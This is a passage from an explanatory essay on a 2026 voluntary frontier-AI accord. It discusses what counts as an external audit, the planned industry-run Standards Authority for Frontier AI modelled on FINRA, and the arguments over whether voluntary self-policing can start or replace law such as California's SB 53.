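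*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit more strictly, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The accord doesn't specify a level, so two companies could both announce an "external audit" and mean very different things.

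Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessments. In confirmation, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow. At the bank, they would read the transcripts of the forty conversations and recount the successes. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use independent methods, so they would attack the chatbot another way and might find a jailbreak that the red teamer had missed. Confirmation is cheaper, and some companies will probably buy only that.

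### A standards authority for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could settle some of these questions. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September that the companies were considering one that would regulate its own members. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information, which cites people familiar with the plan. The companies don't appear to have published a charter or joint statement, so most of what is known comes from these reports.

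The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could give the accord the definition of an auditor that it lacks, but probably too late for the first audits, because the six companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December.

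The founders modelled the planned authority on FINRA, a private, industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA has powers that the new authority may not get. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, whereas an AI developer could leave a purely voluntary authority if it disliked a ruling. FINRA can also fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

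The three companies seem to have understood this, since they first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Without such oversight, companies would be certifying the auditors who check them. Independent directors, published rules and funding that members couldn't withdraw after a bad report would all help, but it is unclear from the reports whether the authority would have any of these, or what enforcement powers it would have.

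### Is voluntary practice a start or a substitute?

Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" and called the accord morally binding. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the recent hacking incidents made it risky to rely so heavily on self-policing, because the effects will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, arguing that developers are racing one another while the public bears the consequences. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan.

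Supporters see the accord as a way to add safeguards without holding back useful work. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, said it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation.

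Their best argument is that an accord can take effect faster than a law. The companies signed the accord in September and are due to have auditors about three months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but regulators could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A law that prescribed the testing methods of 2021 would also have been badly out of date by then.

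But law isn't always that slow. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect on 1 January, also about three months later. The voluntary route was still quicker, since the legislature took most of a year to pass SB 53 and an earlier bill had failed, but the difference was roughly one or two years rather than five, and SB 53 carries penalties.

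Voluntary promises have some legal force. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and didn't might face a similar claim, although a promise that it "will aim to" hire one would be hard to enforce.

Voluntary practice could lead to law or replace it. The accord leaves room for the first, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A year of audits would show lawmakers what an audit costs, what access auditors need and which findings companies resist, but only if the companies published enough about the audits, which neither the accord nor the December deadlines require.
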